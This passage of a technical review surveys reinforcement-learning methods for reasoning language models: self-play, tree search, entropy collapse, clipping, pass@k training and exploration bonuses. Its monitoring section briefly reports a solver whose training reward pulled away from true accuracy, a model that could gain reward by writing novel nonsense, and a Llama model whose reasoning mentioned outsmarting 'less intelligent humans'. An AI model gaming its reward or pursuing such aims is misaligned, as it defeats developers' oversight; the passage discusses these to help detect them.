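$L(y)$ is the learner's prediction error on the sequence $y$, and $\theta_{\text{half}}$ are its parameters at the halfway point of training so far. $P$ rescales each parameter as the optimizer does. The reward is large when learning from a sequence would move the parameters along the same line as the learner's recent progress. A sequence the learner already predicts well receives little reward because it produces almost no gradient, and random bytes receive little because their gradients point in unrelated directions.

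The generator discovered programs for recognizable sequences, including powers of 3 by round 256 and Fibonacci numbers by round 512. The researchers found neither in 164 million programs drawn at random from the same language. The learner also got steadily better at predicting text, images, music and speech without training on any of them. It could learn simple tasks, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers, from examples in its input.

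This is evidence that self-play can produce general patterns that help with real data, but not yet about reasoning in large models. The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and training on sequences from a hand-designed grammar worked better than self-play for text and code. The researchers also chose settings such as the learning rate by checking performance on real text and DNA. They acknowledge that no amount of such training could teach the learner facts about the world.

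### What self-play takes from outside

One argument for self-play, made by Zhao and colleagues, is that experts cannot keep writing enough good problems. They also argue that a system that surpasses people may learn little from problems people write. They borrow the phrase "era of experience" from David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton used it in 2025 to call for an era in which AI learns mainly from interacting with its environment instead of from human data.

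Liu and colleagues share the goal but doubt that a model can reach it alone. A proposer and solver with the same knowledge have little to surprise each other with, and errors in unchecked answers build up. In practice, each system depends on something outside the loop:

| System | What decides the right answer | Other outside help |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | Pretraining |
| R-Zero | The solver's majority vote | Pretraining |
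| R-Diverse | The solver's majority vote | Pretraining; two models that compare questions |
| SPICE | An answer taken from a document | Pretraining; 20,000 documents |
| Self-guided self-play | Lean | Pretraining; 3,323 targets; a hand-tuned prompt for the guide |
| Self-play pretraining | The output of a program | Settings chosen using real data |

"Zero data" means that nobody supplied problems and answers for reinforcement learning, but the models had already been pretrained on a great deal of human mathematics and code. Self-guided self-play also used two OpenAI models, one to remove impossible targets and one to write examples of correctly formatted ratings. The researchers also revised the guide's instructions after reading the theorems it failed to reject.

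AlphaZero needed no such help because the rules of Go determine both who wins and what the program should get better at. Python and Lean can check whether an answer is right, but they can't determine which of the endless valid problems are worth solving. The strongest evidence for self-play comes from Bailey and colleagues, who used target problems to decide this. Developers who already have problems that their model cannot solve can use self-play to write easier ones that lead up to them. The evidence so far does not justify giving up good human-written problems where they exist.

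### Signs to monitor

Because the model writes its own problems, a rising success rate during training may mean only that the problems got easier or the labels got worse. Developers should look for these signs instead:

- **Reward pulls away from accuracy.** Pu and colleagues tested an early warning by letting some invalid programs through the filter, with agreement as the solver's reward. At 5%, the gap between training reward and true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely moved. At 40%, accuracy on the trained task was 0.004, yet an average over several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting value. Developers therefore need a separate test of the exact skill they are training.
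- **Few new problems qualify.** If almost all proposals are invalid, too easy or too hard, the solver is mostly practicing old problems.
- **Solve rates cluster at 0 and 100%.** With one training method, Bailey and colleagues' solver lost so much entropy that it nearly always succeeded or failed at a given theorem. The proposer then earned almost nothing and stopped learning.
- **Problems repeat or grow strange.** Comparisons should cover earlier rounds and the method of solution. Sudden growth in length, or a single grammatical form taking over, is a reason to read the problems.
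- **Labels become less accurate.** Where the labels come from votes or documents, someone should check a fresh sample in every round, since a figure from the first round says little about harder problems later.

Developers should also read samples of the solver's reasoning. Zhao and colleagues' Llama model occasionally wrote alarming passages, including one about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and checking only its final answers would not have revealed them.

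## Using tree search to train language models

AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) gave its network a better training target for every position, while GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an answer. Searching over partial solutions could show which step went wrong, and it might find solutions that independent attempts miss. Many researchers have therefore tried to adapt MCTS to text, with mixed results.

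### Building a tree out of text

The rules of Go define a move, but for text the developer has to choose a definition. If each token is a move, the model has tens of thousands of options at each step, and an answer can be thousands of moves deep. Larger moves, such as a reasoning step, a block of fixed length, or a stretch of reasoning that ends in a tool call, make the tree shallower. Some systems treat a whole solution as one position, and each move rewrites it. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), explains that small moves allow precise feedback but multiply the branches, while large moves keep the tree small but make the feedback coarse.

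The search also needs a value for each partial solution. This value can come from finishing the solution several times and counting the successes, from a step grader, or from the model's rating of its own work. When a verifier can check final answers, the search can average the results of all the attempts that passed through a given point. Averaging suits mathematics, where single results are noisy. For code, Wei and colleagues recommend passing back the best result instead, since one program that passes the tests is enough.

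Finally, developers use the search results to train the model. They can fine-tune it on the best paths, or they can turn the tree's values into advantages. *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version of the second approach. As in *Rewarding Progress*, each stretch of text is credited with the change it makes in the estimated chance of success. In the 2026 paper, the estimate at a branching point is the share of attempts through it that succeed.

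Suppose 2 of 8 attempts at a problem are right, and both share an opening with two failed attempts. The value is 0.25 at the start and 0.5 after the opening, so the opening has an advantage of +0.25. From there, the successful continuations get +0.5 and the failed ones get −0.5. Ordinary GRPO would give every token of the two failed attempts an advantage of −0.58, including the tokens in the useful opening.

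According to *TRACE* (2026), Tree-GRPO compares each attempt both with others in the same tree and with all attempts at the same problem. According to *CATPO* (2026), TreeRPO samples several continuations after every reasoning step so that it can directly compare steps that follow the same beginning.

A tree can also save computation. If 8 attempts share their first half, the model writes 4.5 attempts' worth of tokens instead of 8. But if the shared half contains a fatal mistake, all 8 fail.

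### Why text is harder than Go

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode on rebuilding AlphaGo, Eric Jang gives two reasons why MCTS has not carried over to language models. The first is breadth, since text has no short list of legal moves. Even with only 4 candidates at each of 10 steps, there are about a million paths, and a search of 128 simulations can follow at most 128 of them.

Jang's other reason is that predicting whether unfinished reasoning or code will succeed is much harder than judging a board position. A model may later correct an error, so a bad step does not always lead to failure, and a derivation that is sound so far may still lack the idea needed to solve the problem. If the estimates are poor, the search explores the wrong branches.

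In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) measured how often tree search uses up its token budget before completing a single answer. They ran DPTS, an MCTS method, on MATH500 with two Llama models and no further training. With a budget of 3,000 tokens per problem, the 8-billion-parameter model produced no complete answer on 74% of the problems. With 10,000 tokens, it produced none on 31%.

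A third difficulty is that the same idea can be worded in many ways. Several methods branch where the model's next-token entropy is highest, assuming that an uncertain model is choosing between different lines of reasoning. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the model was choosing between "can" and "need", but the reasoning that followed was identical. They branch where entropy is high and the likely next tokens also differ in meaning, and they sometimes restart an attempt from the beginning.

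### What DeepSeek tried

DeepSeek's team ran into the first two problems when it tried MCTS. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the team prompted the model to mark off its reasoning steps, then searched over those steps using a value model trained beforehand. The team trained both the policy and the value model on the answers the search found, then repeated the cycle, much as AlphaZero does.

The space of possible texts was far larger than in chess, so DeepSeek capped the number of continuations from each point. This could leave the model stuck on the best of a poor set of options. The value model guided every step of the search, but it was hard to train it to make fine distinctions, so the policy and the value model did not keep improving each other. DeepSeek concluded that MCTS can raise scores at test time if a good value model already exists, but that repeatedly improving a model through its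 own searches remains a major challenge.

This evidence comes from a capable team with a great deal of computing power, but DeepSeek published no scores or budgets for these experiments. The experiments show that a direct copy of AlphaZero's method is hard to get working, but they don't show whether a better design would succeed.

### rStar-Math

In the same month, January 2025, Guan and colleagues published a success with a different design. Their system, rStar-Math, makes each step easier to check by having the model write it twice, once in words and once as Python code. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* summarizes the method, which runs for four rounds on a collection of 747,000 math problems:

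1. Search for solutions with MCTS, and discard steps whose code does not run.
2. Give each step a value according to how often it leads to a correct answer.
3. Fine-tune the policy on the best solutions.
4. Train a step grader, then search again with the new policy and grader.

The grader learns which of two steps is better and does not have to predict an exact value. This avoids part of DeepSeek's difficulty, because noisy search results can be used to tell good steps from bad ones more reliably than to score each step precisely.

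rStar-Math raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH benchmark from 58.8% to 90.0% and solved 53.3% of the AIME problems, using a search at test time in which a trained grader chose among many solutions. When the final model answered only once, it scored 78.4% on MATH and 26.7% on AIME. Training accounts for about 20 of the 31 points gained on MATH, and test-time search for the rest. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model, which was trained without tree search, scores 83.6% on MATH with a single answer. A much larger model also supplied the solutions for rStar-Math's first round. The results are therefore good evidence that a small model with a trained grader benefits from search, but weaker evidence that search produces better training data than other methods.

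### DeepSearch and its compute

In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) used MCTS during reinforcement learning with a verifier. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Nvidia model that had already trained for 3,000 steps and had nearly stopped improving. To limit computation, they searched only on problems the model solved less than 25% of the time, and they stored correct solutions to avoid searching for them again.

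DeepSearch compares all the unexpanded points in the tree and continues from the most promising one, instead of starting every simulation at the root. Deeper points get a small bonus in this comparison. If a round of search finds no correct solution, training uses the wrong solution in which the model was most confident. This gave an average score of 62.95, against 62.09 with a random wrong solution.

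The scores below are averages over six math benchmarks:

| Further training | Steps | GPU hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.70 |
| Ordinary training | 325 | 326 | 61.78 |
| Ordinary training with a KL penalty | 785 | 789 | 62.08 |
| Ordinary training with a KL penalty | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02 |
| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95 |

Wu and colleagues say that DeepSearch uses 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than the longest ordinary run. The saving applies only to the final stage, because the starting model had already taken 24,000 GPU hours to train. With nearly equal computation, DeepSearch scored 1.2 points higher than ordinary training. That is a useful gain for a model that has plateaued, but it does not show that search could replace the long training that came before.

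The details of the method mattered more than the decision to use a tree. The first version, with a simple rule for updating step values, scored 60.27, lower than the model it started from. Better value updates and advantages raised the score to 62.32, and choosing among all unexpanded points added the final 0.63. The searches are also slow, with one tree taking about 18 minutes on very hard problems under the final settings.

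### Comparisons with GRPO

Other researchers have compared tree methods with GRPO and its variants when both start from the same model. Zhao and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 math problems and measured pass@8 on four benchmarks. TreePO branches after blocks of fixed length, FR3E branches where entropy is high, and ROSE is their own method:

| Model | GRPO | Best GRPO variant | TreePO | FR3E | ROSE |
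|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 48.5 | 47.1 | 46.1 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 50.6 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.4 | 28.6 | 26.9 | 28.8 | 31.7 |

TreePO never beat the best method without a tree, and FR3E beat it only once, by 0.2 points. ROSE led on all three models, by 2.8 to 4.7 points. This suggests that varied branches matter more than the tree itself, but ROSE's lead is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues report each method's best score on each benchmark during training, which favors lucky peaks. Two of the four benchmarks also have only 30 problems, so solving one more adds 3.3 points to the score on that benchmark.

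The reported gains from other tree methods are modest. *TreeRPO* (2025) beat GRPO by 2.9 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and used 18.1% fewer tokens. In *TreeAdv* (2026), the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B rose from 60.6% to 62.0% while its answers became 23% shorter. Shorter answers are plausible because separate advantages for each segment avoid rewarding useless steps merely for appearing in a correct attempt. They also save computation each time the model runs, which may be worth more than one or two points of accuracy.

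### Counting ideas instead of wordings

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, argue that these modest gains have a common cause. In the version of MCTS they use, with its usual bonus for rarely visited branches, the score of a branch $a$ is

$$Q(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log(N_{\text{total}}+1)}{N(a)}}$$

where $Q$ is its average value, $N(a)$ its visit count and $c$ a constant. In board games, the same move is always the same branch. In text, a rewording of a familiar idea starts a new branch with a new count.

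Suppose the search has visited branch A 8 times, and branches B and C once each. B repeats A's substitution in different words, while C tries another method. With $c = 1$, the bonus is 0.55 for A and 1.55 for both B and C, so it encourages repeating the substitution as much as trying the new method. If A and B shared a count of 9, each would get a bonus of 0.52, and only C would keep its bonus of 1.55.

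Zhang and colleagues calculate the cost as *regret*, the reward that a search loses by trying worse options instead of the best one. Let each worse strategy $j$ have $m_j$ equivalent wordings and fall short of the best strategy by $\Delta_j$. Over a large number of tries $T$, the regret grows like

$$2\log T \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\Delta_j} \;\text{ with separate counts,}\qquad 2\log T \sum_j \frac{1}{\Delta_j} \;\text{ with shared counts.}$$

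If every bad strategy has $m$ wordings, the exploration term is therefore $m$ times as large, because the search has to rule out each wording separately. For one bad strategy with 5 wordings and a shortfall of 0.5, the term after 1,000 tries is about 138 if the wordings are counted separately and 28 if they are counted together. The proof assumes that the search can identify which wordings are equivalent and that the best strategy has only one wording. It also applies to very long searches, while the training searches in the experiments stopped after 24 iterations. The theorem explains why separate counts waste effort, but it cannot be used to predict how much a practical fix will help.

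### The repair and its results

The obvious fix for redundant branches is to merge similar ones, but a wrong merge cannot be undone. Mahila and colleagues tested a method that merges branches whose similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. On grade-school problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, 1,308 of 1,319 searches ended because nothing remained to explore, so a larger budget could not help them.

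Zhang and colleagues leave the branches separate and estimate how familiar each one is. Whenever the model produces a piece of reasoning, they assign a new list of random labels, each +1 or −1, to the model's internal representation of it and train a small network to predict them. For each position in the list, the best prediction is the average of the labels assigned to that representation so far. After one visit the average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After $n$ visits the random signs partly cancel and the expected square is $1/n$, so inverting the square gives an estimated count. Rewordings tend to have similar representations, so a visit to one also raises the estimated count of the others.

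They trained two models on math problems with a Python tool and tested them on five contests. The table gives accuracy averaged over 16 answers per problem. "Best bonus" is the best of three methods that encourage exploration without a tree.

| Training | Answering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, no tree | Sampling | 21.63 | 51.96 |
| Best bonus, no tree | Sampling | 23.92 | 53.83 |
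| Standard MCTS | Sampling | 22.33 | 53.29 |
| Learned counts | Sampling | 24.25 | 54.00 |
| DAPO, no tree | Standard MCTS | 27.54 | 59.67 |
| Standard MCTS | Standard MCTS | 27.83 | 62.13 |
| Learned counts | Standard MCTS | 29.00 | 63.79 |
| Learned counts | Learned counts | 32.79 | 66.50 |

When both training and answering used learned counts, accuracy was 4.96 and 4.37 points higher than with standard MCTS. Most of that gain came from the search at test time. When the trained models sampled answers without search, learned counts beat the best method without a tree by only 0.33 and 0.17 points, too little to distinguish from chance on 150 problems. Someone who wants a model that answers without search has little reason to prefer this method to an exploration bonus that needs less compute.

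No verifier is available at test time, so the search rewards whichever final answer is most common so far and tends to collect answers that agree with the majority. A plain majority vote can also be more accurate than a single sample, so even the test-time gain needs to be compared with the gain from a majority vote that uses the same number of tokens. That comparison would show how much the tree itself contributes.

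The comparison between the two kinds of counts is fairer, since both use the same search budget. Search with learned counts generated 22% fewer tokens on the 4B model and 42% fewer on the 7B model, in about the same time, and added at most 20% to training time. However, updates to one branch only weakly affect the estimates for similar branches. After 16 updates on one branch, the estimated count rose by 5.5% for a branch with the same reasoning and fell by 3.2% for a branch with different reasoning. Part of the gain came from using the learned counts to select unfamiliar attempts for training. On the 7B model, combining this selection with ordinary visit counts in the search scored 30.63, more than half of the way from standard MCTS to the full method. On the 4B model, it made almost no difference.

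### AlphaProof

Formal mathematics avoids several of these problems. A move in Lean is a *tactic*, a short command such as "split this goal into cases". Lean immediately rejects an invalid tactic, and after a valid one it computes exactly what remains to be proved. Two differently worded tactics that leave the same goals are easy to recognize as equivalent. When no goals remain, the proof is correct, so the search doesn't need a value model to judge finished proofs.

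Google DeepMind used these properties in AlphaProof, which it announced in July 2024 and described in *Nature* in 2025. Its network proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. The network first trained on code and mathematical text, then on human-written Lean proofs. The main training loop follows AlphaZero:

1. A language model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, in many versions, for about 80 million statements.
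2. Tree search tries to prove or disprove each statement.
3. Lean checks the result.
4. The network trains on the proofs and disproofs, and the improved network guides later searches.

A bad translation does less harm in training than in a test. The system can still learn by disproving a false statement or by proving a theorem that differs slightly from the original.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains at test time. A language model writes many variations on the problem, such as special cases and generalizations, and the system runs the same training loop on them. As it learns to prove the variations, it gets better at the original problem.

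At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. People translated the problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof, which needed days of computation, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

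AlphaProof shows that search and learning can keep improving each other when outcomes can be checked exactly. But this does not mean difficult mathematics requires tree search, since DeepSeekMath-V2 did well on the 2025 Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language and a learned grader.

### Board-game searches as training text

Another way to get exact outcomes is to run the search in a domain with exact rules and turn the results into text. Molfetta and colleagues trained game programs related to MuZero on four small board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. At each position, a program ran 50 simulations, and a converter turned the results into a short text giving the chosen move, an alternative and a likely reply. Replaying the moves confirmed every statement about the board. The language model then learned from about 15,600 examples, a fifth of which were simple questions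 about the position.

The best results came from letting the language model write its own answers. A frozen copy of the same model, which could see the analysis from the search, supplied target probabilities for each token. The table shows the average over six math benchmarks:

| Model | Before | Imitating the search text | Rule-based player | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 30.3 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
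| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 75.4 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

Most of the gain from 24.1 to 36.6, achieved without any math training, also appeared in the control. The control, shown in the "Rule-based player" column, used the same training method with moves from a simple fixed program that does no search. It gained 9.8 of the 12.5 points, so search added at most 2.7. On the other models, the results with search were within half a point of the control.

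The starting score may also be too low. Molfetta and colleagues measured 56.4 on MATH500 for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base, while Yin and colleagues measured 71.6 for the same model in their experiments with chat prompts. After training on games, the model scored 74.0. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish an answer in the required format, which the game examples also require. Training on games with random or poor moves would test this.

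The 4B model's win rate on 15 games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45% with search data and to 35% with the rule-based player. Models seem to learn to compare moves from search records, but the evidence that they learn mathematics from them is weak.

### When search repays its cost

Tree search is most promising when a program can check the final result and the problems are too hard for ordinary sampling. When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, the group provides no training signal, but a search that finds one correct path does. On problems that the model already solves half the time, plain sampling gives enough variety with less compute. DeepSearch searches only on problems with low success rates, which is therefore a sensible approach for any project.

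Wei and colleagues warn against search when the value estimates correlate poorly with correctness, because more search can then lower accuracy. They also warn against it when checking takes so much computation that little is left for exploring, and they suggest using about 20–30% of the computation for evaluation. They expect only marginal gains in open-ended writing, which has no reliable check.

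Before adopting tree search, developers should test simpler methods with the same compute budget. A search that uses as much compute as 64 independent attempts is worthwhile only if it finds more solutions than those attempts would. The comparison should count all the tokens the search generates, including those in abandoned branches, and the time spent on evaluation. It should also test the trained model with and without search, because the two results can differ as much as they did for rStar-Math.

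## Getting varied attempts without a search tree

Most reasoning models explore only by random sampling. Suppose the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 16 attempts then has a 1.6% chance ($1-0.999^{16}$) of containing at least one success. In the other 98.4% of groups, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from nearly all the computation spent on that problem. A hint that raised the success rate to 5% would raise the share of groups with a success to 56%.

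Problems like this are common. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in a widely used math collection when given 32 attempts at each. Training can worsen the shortage because it tends to make a model's attempts more alike.

### Entropy collapse

Training makes the tokens that the policy already favors even more probable, because they appear in most of its successful attempts. This leaves less probability for the alternatives, so the next group of attempts varies less. The result is *entropy collapse*, a steep fall in entropy early in training. *What Broke & Why* reports a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

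To plot entropy, developers average it over the tokens in each attempt, as entropy rewards do, and then over a set of problems, as in *No Free Lunch* (2025). The chart should show this average at each training step beside accuracy on held-out problems. It should use the same problems at every step, because a batch of easy ones can lower the curve even if the model hasn't changed.

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues found that score and entropy follow a predictable curve:

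$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

$R$ is the test score, $H$ is the average entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. As entropy falls to zero, the score approaches a ceiling of $b - a$. The pattern held for eleven models from four families. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. The formula also gives 76% for a model whose entropy starts at 0.3 and falls by 73%.

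On this curve, higher entropy means a lower score, so preserving entropy helps only if it moves the model to a better curve. Entropy falls when already likely tokens receive high advantages and rises when unlikely tokens do. Cui and colleagues therefore tried to reach a better curve with two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrain the update on the few tokens that contribute most to the fall. According to *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training library verl, KL-Cov raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7B model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32B model.

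However, not every training run follows this curve. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied an entropy bonus only when entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy stayed near that level, yet the model's score on the 2024 AIME kept rising and passed that of a run whose entropy had collapsed. Across benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 to +0.63. The experiments used only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose scores also rise with random rewards, so they are better evidence against a universal trade-off between entropy and accuracy than for the bonus as a remedy.

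### Looser clipping and fewer wasted groups

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, traces part of the collapse to clipping. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping applies, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. If a token's probability rose by the maximum allowed with each new batch of attempts, it would take 22 batches to climb from 1% to over 50% under the old limit and 16 under the new one. The lower limit should stay at 0.2, because entropy collapsed further when Jin and colleagues loosened it to 0.28 instead.

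DAPO also drops every group whose attempts are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. Its developers added these and three other changes to GRPO one after another, training Qwen2.5-32B:

| Change, in order of addition | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore attempts cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Looser upper clipping | 38 |
| Gradual penalty for overlong attempts | 41 |
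| Equal weight for every token | 42 |
| Drop uniform groups | 50 |

Each gain depends on the changes before it, so the table does not rank the changes. Dropping uniform groups makes each update more informative, but it does not help the model solve anything new. On a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000, this method discards 98.4% of the groups.

Looser clipping has limits too. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the positions where training had changed the model's next-token probabilities most. Under DAPO, only about 5% of the tokens that newly became most likely at those positions had a probability below 1% in the base model. Looser clipping raised that share, but training still mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

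### Longer runs and larger groups

Prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), from Nvidia, addresses training runs that stop improving after a few hundred steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that a KL penalty measured from a fixed reference grows as the policy improves, until it outweighs the reward. ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and resets the optimizer, so the penalty starts again from near zero. ProRLv2 also uses DAPO's looser clipping and drops groups of attempts that all receive the same reward.

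ProRLv2 still leveled off after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued from that point with 512 attempts per problem instead of 16. Mathematics scores kept improving, while with 16 attempts they leveled off and then fell. Larger groups also used the hardware better and nearly doubled the rate of generation.

BroRL's explanation is that an update can take probability away from correct approaches that no attempt used. In a simplified analysis of one update, the effect of an unused approach with probability $p$ is proportional to $p^2(1-p)^N$, where $N$ is the number of attempts. For an approach with a probability of 1%, going from 16 attempts to 512 cuts the factor $(1-p)^N$ from 85% to 0.6%. At a probability of 0.1%, the factor falls only from 98% to 60%. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) also objects that covering very rare solutions this way takes prohibitively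 many attempts. In the 1-in-1,000 example, a group of 512 contains a success 40% of the time and takes 32 times as much sampling as a group of 16. The evidence for BroRL also comes from a single 1.5B model.

### Rewarding a group for one success

Ordinary training rewards each attempt separately, so a policy does best by repeating its safest answer. *Pass@k training* rewards a set of $k$ attempts if at least one is right, which makes repetition pointless when the policy is unsure. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, derived the advantages by averaging over every possible set of $k$ within a larger group. If $W$ of $N$ attempts are wrong, the share of sets with a success is

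$$\bar R = 1 - \binom{W}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

and a correct attempt has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-\bar R)/\bar R}$. For groups of 8 and $k = 4$, the values compare with GRPO's as follows:

| Correct attempts | GRPO, if correct | Pass@4, if correct | Pass@4, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | +0.52 | −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| 7 | +0.38 | 0 | 0 |

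Pass@4 training gives very little weight to a problem the model solves half the time, because almost any four attempts include a success. It puts more weight on harder problems and penalizes wrong attempts less. The advantages are also smaller overall, so Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate to compensate.

On a set of logic and number puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@1 of 12.9% with ordinary training, 17.9% with pass@k training, and 30.8% with pass@k training followed by ordinary training. The 32B model benefited much less, scoring 45.2%, 44.5% and 46.8% respectively. Much of the 7B model's gain came from cryptography puzzles, where it reached 1.2% with ordinary training and 96.9% with the two-stage version. The 32B model reached 95.8% on those puzzles with ordinary training alone. Pass@k training seems to have helped a small model that was stuck, and it may not produce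 similar gains elsewhere.

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that other researchers have seen pass@1 fall under pass@k training, so the second, ordinary stage is worth keeping. A more basic limit, shown in the first row of the table, is that pass@k training has nothing to reward when every attempt fails. Qu and colleagues found that raising $k$ on problems their model almost never solved reduced both the average reward and the number of problems solved.

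### Bonuses for novelty

Another approach gives extra reward for unusual attempts. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses for rare final answers, for correct attempts to which the policy assigned low probability, and for unfamiliar internal states. A common version of the last kind, sometimes called a curiosity bonus, is random network distillation. A small network with fixed random parameters turns the model's internal representation of an attempt into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The second network predicts well for attempts like those it was trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar attempt.

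*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) gives this novelty bonus only to correct attempts. With a bonus weight of 0.5, two correct attempts with novelty scores of 0.2 and 0.8 receive rewards of 1.1 and 1.4, while a wrong one receives −1. Giving the bonus to all attempts made training unstable, because the model could increase its reward by writing novel nonsense.

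Even with this safeguard, adding the bonus to DAPO made attempts more varied but slightly less accurate, and it lowered scores on tests of general knowledge. A reward for mathematics cannot detect such damage. Punjwani and Goldblum therefore gave exploration to a separate model:

1. Train a copy of the model, the explorer, with the novelty bonus.
2. Keep the shortest correct attempt at each problem, up to 500 in all, excluding unfinished and repetitive ones.
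3. Fine-tune the original model on those attempts.
4. Train it further with the ordinary reward.

After a total of 300 reinforcement-learning steps, the method beat DAPO on two Qwen3 models and Ministral-3-3B, even when DAPO ran for four times as many steps. Each step covered only 4 problems, so the result may not carry over to large runs.

A bonus for variety adds little where attempts already vary. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a test with agents that look up documents, in which the original model already used 40 to 45 different sequences of queries per problem. After training with a bonus for retrieving an unusual set of passages, the model could solve 4 new problems but could no longer solve 3 others, a smaller net gain than from training without the bonus.

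### Starting from a partial solution

The remedies so far only work if the policy sometimes succeeds. Qu and colleagues studied problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. An entropy bonus made entropy explode without making more problems solvable, and looser clipping did no better.

Their method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), gives the model the opening of a human-written solution and tells it to continue. The hint is the shortest opening from which the original model succeeds at least once. Training uses each problem both with and without its hint, and it never trains the model to reproduce the hint itself. The table gives percentages, with pass@1 for the two contests:

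| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard problems and hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| The same, with hints | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

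HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. The hard problems are the training problems, so only the contest scores measure performance on new problems.

Training only on hard problems, without hints, raised pass@16 from 7.4% to 32.9%, because the model occasionally solved one by luck and training reinforced those successes. Adding easy problems erased much of this gain. Qu and colleagues attribute the loss to *ray interference*, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn reward and hinders progress on the rest. Hints made the most difference with this mixture of easy and hard problems, which is also closest to ordinary practice.

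Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with hints helps the model solve problems without them because it often restates the hint's ideas in its own words and so learns to reach them itself. When they instructed it not to restate the hint, it solved more problems with hints but did worse without them, which supports this explanation. The method needs written solutions, and they tested it on one model.

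### Which remedies last

Fixed entropy bonuses have worked least well. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), plain GRPO ran out of entropy after about 175 steps. A fixed bonus prevented that, but entropy began to swing wildly and the score leveled off at about the same step. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), Qwen3-8B-Base's pass@k curve with an entropy bonus nearly matched its GRPO curve from 1 attempt to 256.

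*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a longer comparison, shows why entropy is a poor target. It tested DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and two other methods on 3B and 7B models, and no method led on every measure. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on and still scored 71.0% on MATH500 with the 7B model, against 77.2% for DAPO. Clip-Cov had the best average at 3B, but its 7B run fell from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its attempts had grown to the length limit, and almost none gave a boxed final answer. Because nearly every attempt failed, training had almost no successes to help it recover.

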